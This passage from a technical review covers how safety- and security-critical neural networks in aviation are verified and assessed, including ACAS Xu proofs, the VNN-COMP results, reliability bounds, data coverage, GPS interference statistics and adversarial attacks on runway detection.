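Interval arithmetic computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁ gives a lower bound on y of 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.2. Since 0.2 is below 0.3, interval arithmetic does not prove the requirement.

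But no input produces 0.2. To get h₁ = 0.4, x₁ must be 0.6, and to get h₂ = 0.1, x₁ must be 0.4. Interval arithmetic ignores this conflict because it bounds each unit separately. Neither ReLU receives a negative number anywhere in the box, so both can be dropped:

y = (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 2x₂

The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the requirement holds.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how units are related by bounding each one with linear formulas in the inputs. These formulas are exact when every unit is either positive for all inputs in the set or zero for all of them. If a unit is positive for some inputs and zero for others, linear formulas can only bound its values from above and below, and the final bound may still be too loose to prove the property.

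The verifier can then use branch-and-bound, which cuts the input set into pieces and bounds each piece separately. In this example, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.4 − w for a piece in which x₁ has a range of width w and x₂ starts at 0.2. Halving the range of x₁ raises the bound to 0.3, which just fails to prove the requirement, and quartering it raises the bound to 0.35, which succeeds. Cutting x₂ alone would never work, because the piece where x₂ starts at 0.2 would still have a bound of 0.2. A verifier's speed depends largely on choosing good cuts.

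A verifier can also branch on a hidden unit. Suppose x₂ could be as high as 0.5, so that x₁ − x₂ might be negative. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂ as before, and its minimum is 0.4. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 0.8 because x₁ is at least 0.4 and x₂ is larger. The network is linear within each case, so the exact minimum is easy to find.

A complete solver continues until it has settled every case, so with enough time it always either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. Interval arithmetic alone is incomplete because it can fail to prove a true requirement. Either kind of method is sound if it never reports a proof of a false requirement.

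Proving a property of a neural network is difficult because the number of cases to check can double with every hidden unit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. The original logic was a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. The 45 neural networks that replaced it took up less than 3 megabytes.

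Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

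Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, the values before and after ReLU is applied, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one at a time and branches on a unit only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after branching on about 10% of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

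They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Result | Solving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
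| 3 and 4: no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead, in two sets of conditions | Proved on 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| 5: "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved on 1 | 5 hours |
| 7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8: with large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 | 11 hours |
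| 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in other regions | Proved on 1 network each | 83 hours |

The networks violated properties 2 and 8 for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The violations of property 2 were acceptable, and the requirement needed correcting. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can have the worst score for a distant intruder if the aircraft is already turning.

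Proving all ten properties would still leave most of the behaviour unchecked. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) observe that formal methods have given strong guarantees for selected properties but have not established that the network fully agrees with the table. Safety Nets fill this gap with stored corrections.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points in one network. At one point, no change of up to 0.025 in the inputs altered the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 did. At three others, no change of up to 0.1 altered it. At one of these three, the proof took four hours for changes of up to 0.1 and six seconds for up to 0.01. Checking global robustness, which involves comparing two copies of the network over all inputs, was feasible only on small networks.

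### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of queries, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular sets with 3,373 queries, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

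The ACAS Xu networks are now easy for the best tools. The competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, a total of 186 queries. Three tools solved every query within the 116-second limit, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The queries included property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without branching, solved only 92.

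The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor and combines it with branch-and-bound. It solved 94% of the regular queries. That percentage would not apply to a real aircraft component, because the people who propose the benchmarks choose the networks and input sets, and some remove queries that are too easy.

Image networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 queries about networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. It also solved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The VGG-16 queries covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

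One set of queries came from networks trained to make proofs easier. One of them, a CIFAR-10 network, correctly classified 83.54% of 10,000 unaltered test images. α,β-CROWN proved that the network classified 66.04% of the images correctly under every change of up to 2/255 per pixel value, and it timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of another 6.58%. The network's accuracy under the worst such changes is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

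A safety assessor can estimate how often images on which the verifier times out will occur in service, and perhaps tolerate them, but a security assessor has to treat each one as a possible attack, because an attacker can keep searching long after the verifier has stopped. In either case, a proved accuracy of 66% is far below an aviation target.

The benchmark closest to the aircraft detector uses YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. It replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one and uses colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. Each image has 8,112 numbers, about 1% as many as one of the detector's tiles. The benchmark requires only that at least one box still identifies the object, so it allows false boxes elsewhere.

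Eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had none, although its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A false counterexample wastes an engineer's time but does not threaten safety, because running the network on it exposes the error. A false proof is harder to notice and could put an unsafe network into service. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to make verifiers output proofs that another program can check.

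### ForMuLA and learning assurance

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) examined how aviation could use formal proofs about neural networks. EASA presents the project as a way to address its learning-assurance objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. The industrial example was a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life from sensor readings, so that an airline can replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals.

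Collins also supplied the competition with three networks for this task. Each has 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from successive moments. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of requirement:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 readings change by between 5% and 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the estimated life.
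- If-then: the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges.

Seven tools solved all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The method seems well suited to the task because the network is small, engineers understand the readings, and checking monotonicity catches an ordinary design error without assuming an attacker.

The project page nevertheless lists the scalability of formal methods as a challenge and calls for more research on networks with many inputs. It also lists the project's results as an input to MLEAP, a research project on approving machine-learning applications that began in May 2022. EASA lists three test applications for MLEAP: ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and maintenance inspection by camera.

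A set of proofs also needs to cover the operational design domain. ForMuLA proposed dividing this domain into subspaces and checking that each contains enough data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that ForMuLA's example combined only mission pattern and operating environment, did not specify the size of the subspaces, and judged coverage from a plot instead of calculating it.

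Their own example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. They divide relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. That makes about 6.1 million combinations for each previous advisory, before they remove those that are impossible or not critical. They count a combination as covered once a single data point falls inside it, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct behaviour there. A functional safety proof could cover every point in the combination, but someone would have to write the requirement for it.

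### Haze and painted patterns

A local robustness proof covers only the changes that the developer specified in the query. Haze, for example, mixes each pixel's brightness with that of the haze. If the mixture is 10% haze with brightness 0.8, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.26. This increase of 0.06 is about twice 8/255, the largest change per pixel value in the competition's CIFAR-10 queries, so a proof for those queries would not cover even this light haze.

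Enlarging the box to 0.06 would include the hazy image, but also every image in which each pixel changes independently by up to that amount. Many of those changes would be far more damaging than haze, so the requirement would probably be false. The developer can instead put a formula for haze in front of the network and let the query vary only the haze's thickness and brightness, which reduces the number of inputs from 786,432 to two. However, the proof covers only haze that fits the formula, and real haze is thicker over longer distances.

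A generative network, which creates images from a few numbers, can replace the formula. One competition benchmark does this for a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the environment. Several tools solved all 60 queries. Their proofs cover only the images that the generator can create, so a safety assessor would still need evidence that these include the images a real camera records.

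Some physically meaningful queries cover very small ranges. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which are presumably smaller than the camera shake on an aircraft in flight.

A painted pattern mainly concerns the security assessor. If the pattern covers 20 by 20 pixels and may have any colours, the query must let 1,200 colour values vary freely. The pattern can occupy 243,049 positions in one tile, each position needs its own query, and all these queries together cover one background image.

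If the aircraft is so distant that it fits inside the square, the attacker can cover it completely with sky-coloured pixels, and no detector could meet the requirement. The security assessor therefore has to define a narrower attack, and doing so may be as difficult as solving the query. One example is paint that stays on the fuselage and leaves the outline of the aircraft visible.

### Rounding on the flight computer

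Most proofs treat a network's sums as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. So (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add the same numbers in different orders and get different results.

Ordinary rounding errors are usually much smaller. In the hand-worked example, the true minimum is 0.1 above the requirement, while rounding errors would be around one ten-millionth. A safety assessor can ask for such a margin in every proof, along with a bound on the rounding error of the real network.

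Rounding errors are more likely to invalidate a proof when the requirement has no margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function sometimes used in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as the input rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that the exact function is monotonic can therefore fail to hold for the program. Checking the program directly would avoid this mismatch, but software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

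The competition organisers faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement and another refute it, with both counted as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output satisfied the counterexample conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result against another tool's proof.

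Small average errors should not reassure a security assessor, because an attacker could design a network to exploit them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. For illustration, a hidden unit could calculate the sum above and activate a harmful part of the network only when the result is 1. A verifier that assumed the other order would miss the harmful behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

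This attack requires control over the network's weights, so a dishonest supplier or someone who compromises the training process could use it, but someone who can only paint an aircraft could not. A proof supplied with a network therefore gives little assurance against a dishonest supplier unless it covers the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network in flight. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs covering this arithmetic are much harder to compute. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem in 2017, when they noted that Reluplex monitored its rounding errors but could not guarantee soundness.

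### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each ACAS Xu property covers a single advisory, but whether aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories. If the system advises a weak left turn of 1.5 degrees per second for five seconds and then a weak right turn for five seconds, each advisory might be acceptable when issued, but the aircraft returns to its original heading and may still be on a collision course.

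A closed-loop proof includes the aircraft's movement, using a method called reachability analysis. The verifier starts with a set of positions and speeds, finds every advisory the network could issue, and calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later. It then repeats the process from the new set. Each step has to enclose all possible movements, so the set can grow until it includes collisions that could never happen.

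Christensen and colleagues cite earlier proofs of collision avoidance for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS prototypes. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two variables present in a real encounter. They also cite a comparison of verification methods for airborne collision avoidance that found no existing tool was both complete and scalable.

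Closed-loop proofs also need a model of the aircraft. In one competition benchmark, tools must prove that a controller keeps a small quadrotor stable, and two tools solved all 80 queries. But the benchmark models the quadrotor's motion with another small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations. A safety assessor would have to account for the error in that approximation, along with wind, sensor delay and the response time of the pilot or autopilot.

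A security assessor must also consider where the inputs come from. The proof that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead holds for every reported position in that region, whether accurate, noisy or forged. But if a false signal places the intruder several miles to one side, "clear of conflict" may be the correct advisory for the reported position, and the proof would remain valid even if the two aircraft were flying towards each other.

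## Reliability estimates from tests and service

Engineers estimate a system's failure rate by running it and counting failures, because a proof that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in some region does not give a failure rate for the whole system. In the simplest model, described in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), each demand on the system is an independent trial that succeeds or fails. The share of failures estimates the failure probability, and a binomial confidence interval expresses the uncertainty from a limited number of trials.

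Testers also need an oracle, which is a way to decide which trials failed. For the aircraft detector, the oracle could be a person who labels the recorded video or a radar that detects the same traffic. Airline service may provide neither, and then the record will not show when the detector missed an aircraft that passed at a safe distance.

### Failure-free hours

A good component may never fail during its tests. The estimated failure probability is then zero, which nobody should believe, so engineers use an upper bound instead. Suppose the component fails in any given hour with probability p, independently of all other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

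(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The example fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which flies 3 million hours a year, would need the following times to support the usual targets.

| Claim, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
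| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the first claim needs about 470,000 hours. Testing cannot feasibly support the claim of 10⁻⁹, even with no failures.

The rule assumes that p stays the same. Retraining the network produces a new component, so strictly the developer has to start counting again. The operational profile must also stay the same. Suppose the detector flies 300,000 hours without a failure and 3,000 of those hours are hazy. The record supports a bound of 10⁻⁵ per hour for that mixture of weather, but only 3/3,000, or 10⁻³, for haze alone. If the operator moves the aircraft to a region where 20% of hours are hazy, the failure rate could be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 20 times the original bound, without contradicting the old record.

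The same calculation cannot bound the failure rate under an attack that never occurred during the 300,000 hours. If nobody painted an aircraft in that time, the bound for painted aircraft is 3/0, which is undefined. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a security claim requires an analysis of a malicious actor.

### Weighting by the operational profile

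The operational profile can be an explicit part of the calculation, as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate a weight w, the probability that the next input falls there, and a probability p that the classifier gets such an input wrong. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

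λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Take the aircraft detector with just three cells and invented numbers.

| Cell | Weight | Failure probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear air | 0.90 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.000009 |
| Haze | 0.09 | 10⁻³ | 0.00009 |
| Other aircraft close to the sun | 0.01 | 10⁻¹ | 0.001 |

The sum gives an average failure probability of 0.0011. But an attacker who can force inputs into the third cell, for example by flying a drone out of the sun, raises the probability to 0.1, about 91 times the average. The attacker doesn't need to paint anything or have a copy of the model's weights. An attacker who can also choose the exact input within the cell may cause failures more often still, because a tenth of the inputs there cause failure and the attacker needs to find only one of them.

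In this example, safety and security engineers would want the same repair, because reducing the third cell's failure probability to 0.01 lowers both the average, to 0.0002, and an attacker's chance of success, to 0.01. They would disagree about a fourth cell with a weight of 10⁻⁹ in which the detector always fails. This cell would add 10⁻⁹ to the average, too little for any test to detect, but an attacker who could reach it would be certain to succeed.

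Dong and colleagues estimate real weights with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each recorded input and adds up the bumps. They make the cells smaller than the smallest distance between recorded inputs with different labels, so each cell should have only one correct label. They then classify random points in each cell and count the errors.

The first test used a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. With the input space divided into 62,500 cells, the average failure probability was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how often inputs fall in them. The weighted figure was higher because the errors clustered near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

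The network's ordinary test error, however, was 1.80%. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, that error rate is already an unbiased estimate of λ, yet the method's result is only about a quarter of it. One possible cause of the discrepancy is the treatment of empty cells, which contain no recorded input and so have no known label. Dong and colleagues give each empty cell the label that the network predicts most often there, so the method counts consistent errors in such a cell as correct predictions.

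The upper limits also look too tight. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published limits equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure listed as the variance. If that figure really is a variance, the limit for the Siemens problem should be about 0.88% and not 0.49%. (If it is a mislabelled standard deviation, the published limit stands.)

The input space of images has far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimated the operational profile in the compressed space. They then tested random changes around a sample of the images. Adversarial training nearly doubled the CIFAR-10 network's ordinary test error, from 8.54% to 16.28%, yet it lowered the estimated failure probability. The random changes reached 0.1 per pixel value, about 25 brightness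 steps, so the estimate favours networks that tolerate heavy noise. That tolerance would be less useful in service with a camera that produces cleaner images.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots. Adversarial training again improved the estimate for a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage. For a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training lowered average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that a loss of this size can make the network less reliable overall.

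The method rests on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues discuss. Developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions rather than the proportions found in operation. Inputs within a cell may not be uniformly distributed, and the estimates for different cells are probably not independent. For images, the calculation also ignores errors in the estimated weights and in each cell's failure probability. The robot studies cover only classification, so object position, detection timing and tracking would each need a separate analysis.

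Random sampling within a cell estimates the share of inputs that fail, which is useful for assessing reliability. Like any other noise test, however, it provides only weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the safety assessment to work out how accurate the network has to be, whereas Dong and colleagues begin with a trained network. The example is an emergency braking system whose camera looks for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and Pai considers only its warning to the pilot. A missing warning is a minor failure condition, because the pilot should see the sign anyway. Under Pai's fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, the learned component may miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

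The network examines 12 images during the approach, and ordinary software confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The component therefore fails if seven or more images are misses. If each image is an independent miss with probability q, the failure probability is

Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i)·qⁱ·(1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires q to be at most 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. On paper, then, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough.

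The results are sensitive to small changes in the model. An earlier study of the same system used a different formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 when five detections were required, whereas Pai's formula gives a limit of about 0.177. Requiring only three detections would reduce the calculated failure probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with the same mediocre network, but would cause more false alarms. That probability is not credible, because it comes almost entirely from the assumption that the misses are independent.

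Pai accepts that misses in different images are not independent, since the images show the same sign moments apart. Pai argues that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirement, and that developers must verify the component on realistic image sequences. This is reasonable as long as they verify the failure rate per taxi operation as well as the miss rate per image. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network misses 9.9% of the images of other signs. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets the requirement, but the component fails in slightly more than one operation in 1,000, five times the objective. An attacker can also make the network miss a chosen sign in every image by putting a sticker on it.

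For the test set, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. The required number of independent samples is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerated difference and δ the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. By comparison, the zero-failure rule would require about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign with no failed confirmation. That is some 180,000 images, but the test makes no assumption about how misses within an approach are related, so it would catch the dirty sign.

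Pai leaves robustness to future work and suggests reserving part of the permitted error rate for failures on abnormal inputs, based on how often such inputs occur. That seems workable for dirt and dead pixels, because an airport or airline could measure how often they occur, but not for adversarial stickers.

### Coverage of the operational design domain

Test data can match the operational profile and still omit whole regions of the operational design domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes two properties that EASA asks for. Data are complete if they include every combination of conditions in the domain, and representative if they follow the distribution the domain prescribes. According to the paper, no published process yet satisfies both requirements.

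A reliability estimate depends mainly on representative data. Complete data is more useful against attack, because it must cover rare combinations of conditions as well as common ones, and an attacker may prefer a rare one.

Stefani and colleagues measured completeness for VerticalCAS, the experimental system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. With nine possible previous advisories, their division of the inputs gives 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advisory and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then reduced it to 76,416 by removing encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically or cannot meet in the time left. For example, an aircraft limited to climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute can change height by at most 533 feet in ten seconds, so it cannot close a gap of 1,000 feet in that time.

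The 1.97 million data points from their existing simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%). Stefani and colleagues point out that the simulations were not designed for coverage, and their program lists the missing combinations so that engineers can simulate them next. The number of data points is a poor guide to coverage here, because the 6,455 covered combinations held about 300 points each on average.

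A security assessor would question some of the reductions. A hostile drone need not fly level. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can close twice as fast, and many of the excluded encounters become dangerous. Two aircraft that are moving apart can start to converge if the drone reverses direction. Stefani and colleagues say developers could leave out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. This is sensible for ordinary traffic, but it removes some of the combinations an attacker might choose.

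Engineers may not know the limits of the domain in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive them from recordings. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded state, with a value of 1 at that state and lower values farther away. The combined score at a new point is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − a_N)

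where each a is the value of one function at that point. A point belongs to the domain if its score exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 10% of further states from the same source would fall outside.

Researchers tested a method for estimating a system's operating domain from recorded states, using 622,110 states from the vertical part of a collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true domain, which was known in this case. But the method recognised only 59% of the valid points in the vertical part and 46% in the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large areas of the domain. Half of the test points were spread evenly over slightly more than the full range of conditions, so a monitor built this way should reject far fewer states in traffic that resembles the recordings.

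The new method handles gaps in the data well. The researchers removed one region from the vertical data and measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from that region. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the remaining points, accepted 54.7% of the removed points, and the new method accepted 4.2%. Marking the region's points as outside the domain reduced the new method's rate to 0.55%.

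Christensen and colleagues stress that the result describes where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so an unsafe condition in the recordings stays inside the domain. They have not tested the method on mislabelled samples or on a shift between development and operation. Since every accepted recording adds its own function, someone who can insert false recordings could enlarge the domain, and a monitor that relies on it would then accept conditions that the developer never meant to allow.

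### Learned image processing in orbit

Satellites have carried learned components for several years. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched Phi-Sat-1 in September 2020 with a small neural network to detect cloud in the satellite's images. The satellite could then discard images that were more than 70% cloud and send down the rest, which saves time on a slow radio link. ESA launched Phi-Sat-2 in August 2024 with several applications, including cloud detection, ship detection and image compression.

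The developers of the Phi-Sat-1 network faced a distribution shift from the start, because the satellite's camera had not yet flown. They trained the network on Sentinel-2 satellite images processed to resemble those of the new camera. Before launch, they reported 92% accuracy on test images of this kind, with 1% false positives (clear images classified as cloudy).

An error rate of 8% is acceptable here because a mistake loses only one image. The network's time in orbit is evidence that a neural network can run on a small satellite. It is hardly any evidence about a learned component whose error could destroy a satellite, because this network did not control steering or power. Its errors are also hard to count because nobody on the ground can check whether a deleted image was really cloudy. The operator has to download a random sample of rejected images to estimate how many good ones the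 network throws away.

### Jamming and spoofing in flight

Aircraft already face deliberate interference with satellite navigation. Jamming overwhelms the satellite signals with noise, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Both are fairly easy because the signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak.

Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Finland had 1,704 cases in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN.

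International totals are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 1,700 a month. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, quotes the founder of a tracking service as saying that around 900 flights are affected a day, or 27,000 a month. These figures evidently measure different things, and none is a rate per flight hour.

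Counts also depend on how willing people are to report. The Swiss regulator received 14,972 reports of aviation incidents of all kinds in 2025, about 7% more than the year before. It names better reporting as one of the main causes, along with more traffic and more conflict regions with disrupted GPS, according to Watson's *Beinahe-Crashs und neue Gefahr aus Russland*. Spoofing and jamming also affect radio communications. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* that such interference had delayed flights and that the FAA had more work to do.

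GPS interference affects more than the map display. Hunt describes false "pull up" warnings at safe altitudes, aircraft positions that jump by miles, and errors in clocks and weather radar. Latvian authorities say that flights remain safe because aircraft have several ways to navigate. Interference nevertheless played a part in at least one crash, that of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight in December 2024, which killed 38 people. Mondo reports that the pilots had lost GPS and could not land at their planned airport, though this was not the primary cause.

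None of these records measures how a learned component responds to an attack, because the affected receivers and warning systems are conventional and the attackers were not trying to fool a neural network. A count of disturbed flights also does not give the number of attempts or the share of them that produced a dangerous output. Airliners have carried very few learned components, if any, so the absence of a known attack on one should not be counted as a failure-free test.

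The records are more useful for checking the assumption that the operational profile is stable. Cases in Latvia rose 49-fold in three years, and the air navigation service links the increase to the war in Ukraine. A developer who used the 2022 figure to weight a "false position" cell would have underweighted it by a factor of 49 in 2025, even if the aircraft and its software had not changed. False positions are now common enough in affected regions to include in ordinary reliability tests. Because their weight can change with the next conflict, the tests should also report the failure probability for that cell separately.

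Interference can also disable safeguards around a learned component. The aircraft detector's safety analysis relies on an attentive pilot, but pilots told Hunt that they sometimes have to silence terrain alarms, and the president of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting them. A runtime monitor that gets the time from satellite navigation is also vulnerable, because a false time could lead it to leave the detector running after dark.

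## Attack experiments on aircraft perception and control

Records of jamming and spoofing do not show how learned components respond to an attack, so researchers attack the components directly. Some experiments alter stored images, some let the attacked network steer a simulated aircraft, and a few test printed patterns outdoors on real drones.

### Runway detection

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that finds runways in camera images. The network is a Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), a standard design that draws boxes around objects. The images come from LARD, a public collection of flight-simulator images of landing approaches, with about 57,000 for training and 52,000 for testing. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes the current version, earlier studies of camera-based landing typically used private data or a single simulator.

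The attacker has the model's weights and can change every pixel value in the image, provided that the total change has a Euclidean norm of at most 1. The score is average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area, counting the overlap once.

| Attacker's aim | Score |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 95.1 |
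| Make the runway disappear | 16.0 |
| Create false runways | 4.3 |
| Disrupt the classification | 2.6 |
| Disrupt the position of the box | 1.6 |

The first score covers the full test set and the others cover 1,000 randomly chosen images, because attacking images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes a lot of computation.

Such an image contains 3,145,728 numbers, so a disturbance of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.00056. That is a seventh of a brightness step in an 8-bit image, too little for an ordinary image file to store. The attacker can do better by concentrating the disturbance on a distant runway. Within a square of 20 by 20 pixels, a disturbance of the same length can change each value by about seven brightness steps.

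The scores do not measure how dangerous each attack would be. The crew can go around if the detector misses the runway, but if it detects a runway in the wrong place with high confidence, the landing system may steer towards it. Lébé and colleagues scored individual images and did not simulate an approach.

### Closed-loop tests of taxi guidance

In a closed-loop test, the network's output steers the aircraft, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue that tests on still images rarely show how perception errors affect planning and control.

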